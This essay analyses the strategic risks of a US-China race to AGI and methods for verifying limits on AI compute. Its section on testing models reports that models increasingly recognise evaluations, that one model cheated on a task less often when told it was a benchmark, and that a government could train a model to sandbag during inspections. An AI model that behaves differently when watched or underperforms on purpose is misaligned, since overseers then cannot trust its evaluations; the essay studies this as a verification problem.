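Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous. She argues this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers that RAND published with the University of Pennsylvania. During this period, governments know that something powerful is coming but not how close their rivals are or what would make them fight. When they cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, they assume the worst. She compares this period to 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union understood each other poorly and went through repeated crises.

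She proposes getting through the interim faster, with enough openness for governments to follow each other's progress through signs such as published test results and the scale of training. She also expects AGI to help by forecasting how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions. If both governments used similar simulations, they might at least agree on which moves were likely to lead to war.

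This remedy shortens the period of ambiguity by making power shift faster, but in the preventive-war models a rapid shift causes the war. In the same collection, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that speed itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety, and that a state which thinks its rival is close to neutralising its deterrent may feel it must strike first. Kreps's case depends on openness. She accepts that a state which opens up while its rival keeps secrets may end up worse off, and that China might prefer secrecy. Without openness, going faster would leave each side less time to find out what the other was doing.

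The two also disagree about how long the interim will last. Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since then has been much closer to Brundage's forecast, which makes a long ambiguous period less likely and a sudden shift more likely.

### A race without a second strike

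Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a mathematical reason why fear of disaster might not slow the race. In his model "preemption" means deploying AGI before the rival does, and neither side can attack the other. Let V be the value of AGI, I the cost of deploying it, π the chance that it turns out to be safe, D the cost of a catastrophe if it does not, and S the share of the benefits that goes to the loser. The two sides then expect

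Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines because an AGI that escapes control harms everyone, so a state choosing between leading and following can ignore it. If the loser gets nothing (S = 0), the state prefers to lead when πV exceeds I. With π = 0.5, I = 10 and D = 1,000, it deploys once V passes 20, although deployment has a positive expected value only above 1,020. Doubling D raises the second threshold to 2,020 but doesn't change the first. Tan calls the gap between the two thresholds the "suicide region".

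He contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that waits survives. There the catastrophe counts only against attacking, so a larger D makes a first strike less attractive, as in the strike calculation. He writes that no second strike is possible in the AGI race because the winner dominates the loser in every domain.

Much of the result comes from that assumption. If the loser still had submarines that could retaliate, it would probably keep much of what it had. With the same numbers, raising the loser's share S from 0 to 0.25 raises the point at which states deploy from 20 to 40, and a share of 0.45 raises it to 200. At 0.5, neither side has a reason to go first. Tan also assumes that the race is under way and that the rival will deploy if this side doesn't. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, look at two countries'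 earlier choice of whether to accelerate. They find that cooperation becomes more stable if both think the risks are greater than the advantage of being first.

Their countries cannot attack each other either. If they could, and their leaders believed the loser of the race would lose everything, r would be a country's chance of losing the race. For two evenly matched rivals, r would be 0.5, which puts the threshold at 0.495. An attacker with q = 0.49 would only just hold back, and a little bad news about the race would be enough to make it attack.

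### How leaders might decide

These arguments show how an attack could make sense, but not how likely one is. Burdette and Demelash (2025) assessed the likelihood in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They listed the political variables that make preventive war more or less likely, applied them to AGI, and drew on three scenarios for how the pressure could turn into war. They concluded that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to fight to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

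The strike calculation suggests one explanation for the second finding, which may seem odd because the state that is behind has more to fear. A state that already has AGI may be much better at finding and disabling its rival's forces, so its q is higher, and it knows what it would lose if the rival caught up. The state that is behind has to attack with weaker tools and without knowing whether its rival will succeed. But a state with a monopoly is in little danger until the rival gets close. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years after 1945 and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its monopoly.

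The newsletter Import AI, discussing a later version of the paper, inferred that briefing leaders accurately about AI could add to the danger, because preventive attack becomes more likely if they believe very powerful AI is coming.

RAND has watched people make such judgments in its "Day After AGI" exercises. In each two-hour game, players act as the US president's senior national security advisers, and someone playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion. Rich Girven of RAND counts 52 sessions in about a year, using nine scenarios. The players were policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. Their combined playing time was more than 1,400 hours, which works out to about 13 people per session. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now counts hundreds of simulations.

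The most relevant scenario is Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report the results in *Infinite Potential*. Players first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company said it had passed a threshold that amounted to AGI, and asked for government support.

The players had to judge whether either claim was true, and what China would gain by being first. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures. Players' views on how large and lasting the advantage would be also affected how seriously they considered measures that could help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who worried more about AI safety than about falling behind were more willing to give up some of the American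 lead for an understanding with Beijing.

This fits the idea that r drives the decision, and it shows that well-informed people given the same facts can reach very different values of r. It is weaker evidence about war, because the players were all on the American side, nobody had to live with the result, and many measures that undermine stability fall short of an attack.

In another scenario, Robot Insurgency, rogue AI agents launched a global cyberattack. According to RAND's report on the exercise, a key need was to work out who was responsible. A government in that position could easily blame its rival for an attack that no government had ordered.

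### Would anyone risk nuclear war over data centres?

Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but neither of those countries has nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues admit that it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless. They add that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that destroying a rival's AI programme may not be possible.

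Rendall and colleagues reply that governments have accepted such risks before. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over a change in the balance of power. They think leaders would be most likely to take such a risk again if they could see that the rival's AI was improving itself very quickly.

The comparison with the Cuban missile crisis is weaker than it looks. In 1962 American aircraft had photographed the missiles, and President Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which gave the Soviet Union a way to back down. Nobody can photograph a dangerous training run, and a rival that had slowed down would struggle to prove it. These differences give a cautious leader reasons not to act, but they leave a leader who does act with fewer ways to end the crisis.

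War could also start without anyone bombing a data centre on the mainland. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to become a war. In such a crisis, both governments would already be near the point where reciprocal fear could provoke an attack. Each would also have to decide how much to trust its command networks, which the other side's AI might have penetrated months before.

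An attack on data centres also leaves the rival's nuclear weapons intact, so it is not a nuclear first strike. The attacker would then risk nuclear retaliation, which could tempt it to attack those weapons too. For an attacker with a q of 0.49, this risk is a strong reason not to attack the data centres, unless it is already convinced that waiting would be as bad.

### Danger without a decision to attack

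A government that fears a disarming strike can also prepare to launch on warning, which means firing its missiles when sensors indicate an attack and before the incoming warheads land. This makes a deliberate first strike less attractive, because the attacker may hit empty silos. But if the warning is false, the government starts a nuclear war while believing that it is retaliating.

Fear also changes how a government reads a warning. Suppose a system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 1% of days without one. If leaders put the chance of an attack that day at 1% before the alarm, the alarm should raise their estimate to 50%. If a crisis had already raised their estimate to 10%, the same alarm should raise it to 92%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect an AI race to push nuclear powers towards hair-trigger alert, in which they have to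 take increasingly ambiguous signs seriously. They add that a race leaves less time to calm a crisis or negotiate a way out of it.

Horowitz doubts that AI must be destabilising, but he sees the main danger in states that fear they could not retaliate. The more confident a state is that it could, he argues, the less reason it has to take risks with AI in its nuclear forces. A state that expects to lose its missiles or its leaders in the first minutes may automate warning, or even the relaying of launch orders, to save time. Horowitz cites the Soviet system Perimeter as a precedent. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders. Historians disagree about whether it was ever fully in service.

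AI could also make people less likely to catch a mistake. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer's report of American missiles was a malfunction. Horowitz worries that a state that fully trusts an AI warning system might cut the number of watch officers, or that an officer in Petrov's position might defer to the machine.

On this argument, capability uncertainty can lead to nuclear war even if q never comes near the strike threshold. War could start because China doubts that its own missiles would survive and then builds a faster but less reliable way of launching them, even if it doesn't believe that it could disarm the United States.

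Some RAND analysts would reduce the fear by making each side harder to disable. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the American AI industry more resilient, so that fewer people expect the first state to reach AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Mazarr suggests hardening, dispersing and hiding parts of the industry. Hardening a data centre lowers r for its owner, because an attack on it is less likely to succeed. Hiding one also lowers r, but it gives Chinese analysts another place where they cannot rule out a secret project.

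## The case for verified limits between two rivals

Chinese and American analysts would worry less about each other's hidden data centres if they could check where the other country's AI chips were and what they were used for. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, buildings to hold them and a lot of electricity. Inspectors can measure all of these, though nobody can measure AI capability itself. People who favour verified limits expect such checks to make waiting look safer by lowering r, the chance a government assigns to its rival striking first or becoming strong enough to dictate terms.

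Inspections could also weaken the motive for preventive war that Debs and Monteiro described. If they made secret programmes hard to run, a state would gain less by starting one, and its rival would have less reason to attack on suspicion alone.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, asked how the American and Chinese governments could check a bilateral agreement if each were willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating. They think verification is feasible even at short notice, but only if governments let inspectors into their data centres, because most technical substitutes for inspection need years of development. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check compliance: features built into the chips, devices that read network traffic, sensors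 such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. They expect a determined state to get around the technical methods until researchers have done much more work on them.

### What the two sides might promise

The most common proposal is a cap on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train one model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four published proposals, whose strict caps range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If an H100, a common Nvidia AI chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, ten thousand of them would reach 10²⁴ in about three days, 10²⁵ in 29 days and 10²⁷ in about eight years. A cap therefore limits the number of chips multiplied by the time they run, and inspectors can check both.

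The two governments could also declare their large data centres and the number of chips in each. This is the easiest promise to check, and a cap depends on it, since nobody can enforce a limit on chips they don't know about.

A ban on certain kinds of AI research is harder to check. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Scher cites an analysis of two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind them with less computing power than eight H100s provide, and Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size. Hardware evidence would catch some of the research, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers also have to test them at large scale. To catch the rest, a verifier would depend on people, and many of Scher's 28 candidate methods are of this kind, such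 as whistleblower rewards, auditors who work full-time inside AI companies, and international search warrants.

Breaking a promise to give AI no authority over nuclear launch would leave almost no hardware evidence. Software that passes on a launch order needs very few chips, and the same computer could run it with or without a step that waits for a human. An inspector who saw the human step could not be sure it would still be there the next day. Checking the promise properly would mean opening nuclear command and control to the rival, which neither government is likely to do.

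Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that uses thousands of chips for several months. One possible rule they list is restricting military models, which a treaty might do by limiting training on weapons data. But they note that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow applications.

### Counting chips from the factory onwards

Inspectors checking a cap first need to know where the chips are. New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants that produce leading AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and then check random samples at every later stop. A registry of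 chips and their owners needs no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart think governments could set one up in less than a year. The politics would be harder, since many of the key factories are in Taiwan.

Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten use estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and has traced 15.7 million to specific companies. It attributes another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for even after more work. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that hold just 15% of the total, although it looked only for large buildings.

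A trusted server could help to verify a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. Someone trying to cheat can't make the reply arrive sooner, only delay it. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) think the United States could use this method to police exports within about a year. Scher and Thiergart estimated two to four years for tracking chips under a treaty, because they assume that the government holding the chips may be able to extract the secret key that identifies each one.

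Inspectors would still have to visit in person, and they could be deceived. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 American indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, whom prosecutors accuse of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. After the real equipment had gone, the men allegedly set up non-working replica servers for an inspection, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check that the machines work and confirm the identity of whoever shows them round. They also suggest asking owners to send back particular chips at short notice, which owners would find hard to do if the chips were in another country.

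### Satellites and power meters

A state that kept some chips out of the registry would need somewhere to run them. Satellites can find the larger sites without anyone's permission, mainly by their cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts and fit into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but they need cooling towers usually used for much bigger buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that, in a test, software that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same sort of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

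Electricity records have a similar limit. Steady power use day and night distinguishes a data centre from an office block, but not from a smelter, paper mill or cryptocurrency mine. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, are more hopeful about infrared cameras, because so much heat is difficult to mask, though they accept that a state could bury a site or carry the heat away. Hiding also gets easier over time, because chips are becoming more efficient. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, so in five years the same computing would need roughly a tenth of the power.

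Inside a known data centre, a verifier could attach meters to the chips and compare the power they use with the jobs the operator has declared. Of the several measurements of this published in 2026, the least encouraging come from Kimpson, Baker and Graham, in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* Using measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, they calculated the largest amount of hidden computing that a power reading cannot rule out, as a fraction of the machine's declared capacity. In the worst case the fraction was 1.16, so the reading ruled out nothing. Even a specific schedule that matched the expected energy use could hide 0.41. The fraction fell to 0.059 when the verifier could re-run the declared work under the same conditions and the operator had to accept the tightest restrictions.

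If that last figure held at a site with 100,000 H100s, the operator could hide the work of 5,900 chips. That is enough to break a cap of 10²⁵ in seven weeks or a cap of 10²⁷ in 13 years. The meter could therefore be adequate for a loose cap but nearly useless for a strict one.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports a better result on a narrower task. A passive meter detected training hidden inside a declared job of answering queries, and over a long training run the test caught most such cases within a day. The test looks for synchronous training, in which many chips update one model in step. Kimpson and colleagues set a harder test by asking how much computing of any kind an operator could hide by shaping its power use. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses similar readings from a newer Nvidia chip, the H200.

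Detection results are better when the operator isn't trying to cheat. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites software that used power, network and processor readings to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator who disguises the work.

### Inspectors

Inspectors can make up for much of this immaturity by counting the chips, installing cameras and watching the doors, so that nobody could carry chips out or bring in undeclared ones. Scher and Thiergart think governments could begin counting in under a year and add jointly monitored entrances in under two.

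Inspectors could also limit what a group of chips can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones to everything outside. A pod could still answer written questions, since text requires sending little data, but it could not usefully join a large training run, in which chips must keep exchanging long lists of changes to the model. Inspectors would check the cables and leave a camera, without needing to see any code. Scher and Thiergart think this may be one of the most effective methods available if an agreement comes soon. The limits would also block some legitimate work with images and video, and new training methods that need less communication could make them less effective.

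Staff are another source of evidence. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people credited with work on OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 on Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 on Google's Gemini. Any of them might disclose what they know, and a verifier could make this more likely through regular private interviews and rewards. Scher also proposes asylum for a whistleblower's family. But a secret project could recruit a small, closely watched team, and AI systems now do much of the work that once required hundreds of engineers.

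### Records of network traffic

Cameras can show that a chip stayed in its rack, but not what it did. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway to record everything that enters or leaves a data centre without revealing it. The gateway would turn each batch of data into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but doesn't reveal its contents. The verifier would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the data. Later, the verifier could pick any hash and demand that the operator submit the data behind it to a secure facility, which would check that the two match.

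Each government would distrust a device built by the other, so the design splits the light in the optical fibres to give each side its own copy of the signal. Each side can then confirm that the other's equipment is working as it should.

So far the gateway exists as a design and a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, roughly 2,500 times as much. Cankaya and colleagues expect proper hardware to reach that speed, because other engineers have built devices that clean up traffic that fast. They think a demonstration would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

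The gateway would still leak, because AI systems produce slightly unpredictable output and an operator could hide information in the variation. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, a site with 200,000 chips could send out about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a large model in under three days. The leak would shrink if models gave exactly repeatable answers. In April 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek released software that makes the output of one of its leading models repeatable, reportedly with little loss of speed.

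Cankaya and colleagues are less worried about very slow leaks, because the results of most useful computing are far too large to pass through them. Submarine hunting is an exception, since the positions of twelve submarines, each to within about 100 metres, would fit in fewer than 500 bits. But the sonar data needed to find them would be much larger, and it would have to come in through the gateway, where an auditor could ask to have it checked.

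### Re-running a random sample of jobs

A matching hash proves that the operator has not changed its records since the data passed through the gateway. To find out whether the declared job produced that data, the verifier can run part of the job again. During training, an operator regularly saves copies of the unfinished model. The verifier picks a saved copy at random, repeats the training up to the next one, and checks whether the result matches that next copy. If the job was answering questions, the verifier generates some of the answers again.

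A dishonest operator might fake records of work it never did. Baker and colleagues describe several defences, such as making the operator take its training data in a random order that it didn't choose, and testing whether the model has memorized the data it was just trained on. Researchers have tried these only in a few experiments. Even honest results can differ slightly between chips, so the verifier has to know how much difference to tolerate. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that lets customers re-check selected steps after a company has trained a private model for them. Its designers built it for commercial disputes, where the cheat has much less money and skill than a government.

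The verifier does not need to repeat much. If a share p of the workloads breaks the rules and it re-runs k of them at random, the chance of picking at least one violation is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose 1% of workloads break the rules. If the verifier re-runs 160 workloads chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one violation is 1 − 0.99¹⁶⁰, or 0.80. Re-running 300 raises it to 0.95. A site with a million jobs needs about as many re-runs as one with ten thousand, but rarer violations require many more. If only 0.1% of workloads break the rules, 160 re-runs have a 15% chance of catching one, and the verifier needs about 3,200 to reach 96%.

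In the strike calculation, a government with r = 0.6 had a strike threshold of 0.40 and attacked even though its chance of success was only 0.49. Suppose that all of its fear is about a secret breakout, and that detection would stop one. A 0.80 chance of detection then cuts r from 0.6 to 0.12, and the threshold becomes

q* = (1,000 − 120) / 1,010 = 0.87

The government now waits. It would have done so after far weaker inspections, because it chooses to wait once r falls below about 0.505, which takes only 18 re-runs. Holding back an attacker with better weapons takes more. If the attacker's chance of success were 0.90, the verifier would need 188 re-runs.

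The figure of 0.12 applies before the inspection. If inspectors find nothing, a careful analyst would raise it, because that result rules out the cases in which they would have caught a cheat. That leaves a 0.12 chance of undetected cheating and a 0.40 chance of no cheating, so r is 0.12/0.52, or 0.23, and the threshold is 0.76. With 300 re-runs, r is 0.07 and the threshold is 0.92. But a rival that expects inspectors to catch it may never try to cheat, in which case r starts below 0.6.

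The verifier also has to detect a violation early enough to stop the breakout. At a site with 100,000 H100s, 1% of the computing equals 1,000 chips, which would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁵ operations. If the verifier spread its 160 re-runs over that period, it would do about one every two days, but it might not find the violation until near the end. To have the same 0.80 chance of finding it within the first month, it would have to do five or six a day.

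### Protecting secrets

To re-run a job, the verifier needs the model, data and code, which are among the things a government would least want to share with its rival. Opponents of verified limits also fear that inspections would reveal a country's weaknesses to its rival. Baker and colleagues suggest a small "trusted cluster" that both sides guard. The verifying side supplies and operates the chips, so it can trust the test results. The side under inspection controls the doors and cables and lets out only a very short answer, such as pass or fail.

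Chips could do some of this work themselves. A feature called Confidential Computing is meant to let two parties combine their data inside a chip without either seeing the other's. The UK AI Security Institute has used it with the AI company Anthropic in a trial of confidential safety tests. Confidential Computing is not yet secure enough for rival governments. Intel reported that in 2024 alone, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of this and related features. Engineers often cannot repair such flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100 chips would cost about $120 billion.

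Ansari rates 20 hardware methods by readiness and finds that the ones treaties most need are the least mature. A tamper-resistant counter inside each chip, for example, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. By then more countries may be able to make advanced chips, which would make the supply harder to control. Scher and Thiergart describe a quicker option, a secure processor next to an existing chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. A simple version that only confirms location might take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and install.

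All these timetables depend on the defences facing roughly the attackers their designers had in mind. Scher and Thiergart warn that a top state hacking operation, which used to involve about 1,000 people, might come to involve 100,000 AI systems working near or above human expert level. Engineers can update software to keep up, but millions of chips and sealed cases would stay as they were.

### When only one side needs checking

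Inspections don't have to be equal. Scher and Thiergart sketch a scenario in which an American company, working with its government, builds an AI system that can do almost all remote work. The United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips, and no other state manages to steal the system. China fears that the Americans will use it to reach superintelligence and threatens war if development continues. To avoid a war that could become nuclear, the two governments agree to let China verify that American AI is advancing slowly. China has so few chips that the United States has little to check in return. China might also receive the previous generation of American models, or a share of the economic gains.

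The United States would give up speed and privacy, but if Chinese inspectors found nothing alarming, r would fall in Beijing and American leaders would have less reason to expect an attack.

The arrangement depends on everyone agreeing about who is ahead. If American officials suspected a secret Chinese project, they would be slowing down without knowing whether China was too, and would probably demand inspections as well. A president might also be reluctant to reward a threat of war.

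### Small secret sites and closed military networks

A verifier learns nothing about chips it has never found by re-running jobs. Suppose half of the original r of 0.6 comes from fear of cheating at known sites and half from fear of hidden sites. A 0.80 chance of detection at the known sites reduces the first half from 0.30 to 0.06, so r falls to 0.36 and the threshold rises only to 0.63. Even perfect inspections of the known sites would leave r at 0.30.

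Koopmanschap and Barten consider detecting hidden sites the weakest part of verification, and find that published proposals cover it less than the monitoring of known chips. They conclude that if a state is actively hiding a site, nobody can fully rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the upper end would be difficult to conceal. A site with 10,000 could break a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP in a month, and one with 100,000 could break a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 290 days. Scher and Thiergart add that a state might link several sites of 5,000 chips each. Even if this made a training run 30% more expensive, a government could easily afford it.

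Armed forces also have data centres that they would never willingly show to a rival. Scher and Thiergart note that a rule covering every medium or large data centre would include some that run classified government networks. They propose tracking AI chips instead of buildings. More than 80% of data centre power goes to work other than AI, so inspectors could leave most sites alone. Tracking chips doesn't solve the problem when a classified network has its own AI chips. Cameras and slow outside connections might be the least objectionable checks there, since neither requires inspectors to read any code, but a military would still have to let in the people who install them.

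Proponents have a better answer for secret sites. If every new chip goes to a monitored building, a hidden stock can't grow, while the declared stock keeps growing and improving. The hidden stock would then be at most the million or so chips that may be missing today, and a state would need to gather a large share of them in one place, with power, cooling and staff, without anyone noticing. Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement can hold back a given level of capability forever, because chips and training methods keep improving. They want verification to cover the most advanced AI, so that other countries have time to understand it and prepare defences before it spreads. Scher and Thiergart aim for checks that would make a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long, but think weaker checks would still be useful in combination.

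These answers are fairly convincing if the fear is that a rival will suddenly reach superintelligence, which would probably require a very large number of chips, but they are much weaker for specialised military systems. A navy might be able to use a few hundred chips inside a closed base to train a model to find submarines, even while its government kept to a cap on training compute and declared every large data centre.

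## The case against verified limits

Opponents of verified limits expect many cases like the submarine-hunting model in a closed naval base. They argue that inspectors would learn too little about a rival's AI to reassure anyone, and that inspections intrusive enough to fix this would reveal too much about the rival's nuclear forces.

### Equal chips, unequal AI

A cap on training compute would slow AI progress but not stop it. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that better algorithms and training data would keep improving models even if the cap were below the amount of compute companies commonly use.

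Two countries under the same computing cap could also end up with unequal AI capabilities. Suppose American researchers triple the value they get from each unit of computing every year, and Chinese researchers double it. After three years, a permitted American training run would achieve 27 times as much as at the start and a Chinese one eight times as much, so one American run would be worth more than three Chinese ones, even though inspectors had found both sides in full compliance. The treaty could lower the cap to offset better methods, but this would make cheating easier. If a cap of 10²⁵ operations halved every year, then after three years a site with 1,000 H100 chips could exceed it in 36 days, and satellites have trouble finding a site that small.

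Another way around a cap is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The weaker model gains some of the ability the stronger one got from a much larger training run, but only its own run counts towards its cap. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) say the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly trained its R1 model partly on the outputs of Western models. R1 reportedly cost less than $6 million to train.

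Chip counts also reveal little about models that a company has not released. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser and one that was 27 years old. An inspector who had counted Anthropic's chips the week before would have had no reason to expect the model's ability to find them.

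Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, conclude that the whole approach rests on a "category error". Arms control counts weapons and caps their number. AI, they argue, is a general-purpose capability more like an industrial base, and countries compete over what feeds it: chips, factories, engineers and electricity. They consider meaningful verification almost impossible against an adversary. They would have the United States keep chips and chip-making tools from China and move as fast as it can. (They disclose that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the part of the article containing this argument, which came out of a conversation between the model and one of them.)

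They are right that counting chips does not measure military strength. But they go too far in writing that computing time and electricity are not amenable to inspections or ceilings, since inspectors can count chips and meter power. Their own policy, an export ban, needs some of the same tracking because it works only if somebody can find out where the chips went. They describe how badly this has gone so far. Singapore has charged three men over servers that allegedly went to undisclosed destinations, and at least eleven Chinese organisations have sought access to restricted chips through cloud services. The better argument for their policy is that a poorly enforced export ban still slows China and does not limit American AI, whereas a poorly enforced treaty could limit the United States more than China.

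### Testing what a model can do

Since hardware is such a poor guide to ability, inspectors could test the models directly, but models increasingly notice when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

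A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's attempt to find out whether it does. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the evidence linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about the size or direction of the changes in behaviour.

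In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, another blogger, peralice (2026), gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

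These results concern honesty, and an arms inspector would care more about ability. A model that cheats less when observed is not necessarily hiding a skill. But a government that wanted to hide a model's ability could train the model to do badly whenever it recognised an inspection, and that would be easier with a model that already recognises tests.

Outsiders can also find it hard to assess a developer that cooperates. METR, an independent evaluator, saw extensive private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much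 of the reasoning on trust. Much of the evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so even the people who saw it were unsure what it meant.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also found that they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. If a treaty set its limit at a threshold like that, the United States and China could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether either side had broken it.

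Supporters of limits can accept most of this, because they don't need to know exactly how strong a rival's AI is. The attacker with a 0.49 chance of success waits once r, the chance it gives to being attacked or overpowered, falls below about 0.505. Ruling out a sudden leap to superintelligence may lower r enough, and a threefold advantage in algorithms would not let a few hundred chips match a hundred thousand. But ruling out such a leap does not help with a model that only has to find submarines or break into a command network.

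Better tests could cover some of those cases, but they require more access. Anthropic's investigators had to look inside the model to learn that it was reacting to the test. A Chinese inspector who could do the same with an American military model would learn much more than whether the United States was keeping an agreement.

### Enough transparency, but not too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, built a theory around this problem. They note that weapons are expensive, so two rivals should often both gain from agreeing to build fewer. Fear of cheating is the usual explanation for why they don't, but a state could remove that fear by admitting enough inspectors. They asked why states so often refuse to do so.

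Their model has a monitoring state and a state that might arm. In each round:

1. The monitoring state either takes some costly action, such as war, sabotage or an arms build-up of its own, or offers a peaceful settlement.
2. The other state decides whether to open itself to inspection, and whether to accept the offer.
3. If it accepts, it may secretly invest in new weapons. The investment costs k and succeeds with probability λ.
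4. If the investment fails, the monitoring state still detects it with probability τ. Inspections raise τ, but they may also help the monitoring state in a war or an arms race.

Let S be the total value that an agreement saves the two sides, which is the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. Let G be what the other state gains by having the new weapons instead of being caught and punished. Leaving aside a small discount for delay, the other state complies only if

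[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, either because the weapons appear or because somebody detects the attempt. The right side is the expected profit from cheating. With λ = 0.1, S = 20, G = 100 and k = 2, inspectors need to catch at least a third of failed attempts. If the weapons are worth twice as much to the cheat (G = 200), inspectors need to catch 89%. Military AI may well require a high detection rate, since a secret project could progress quickly and might bring a large advantage.

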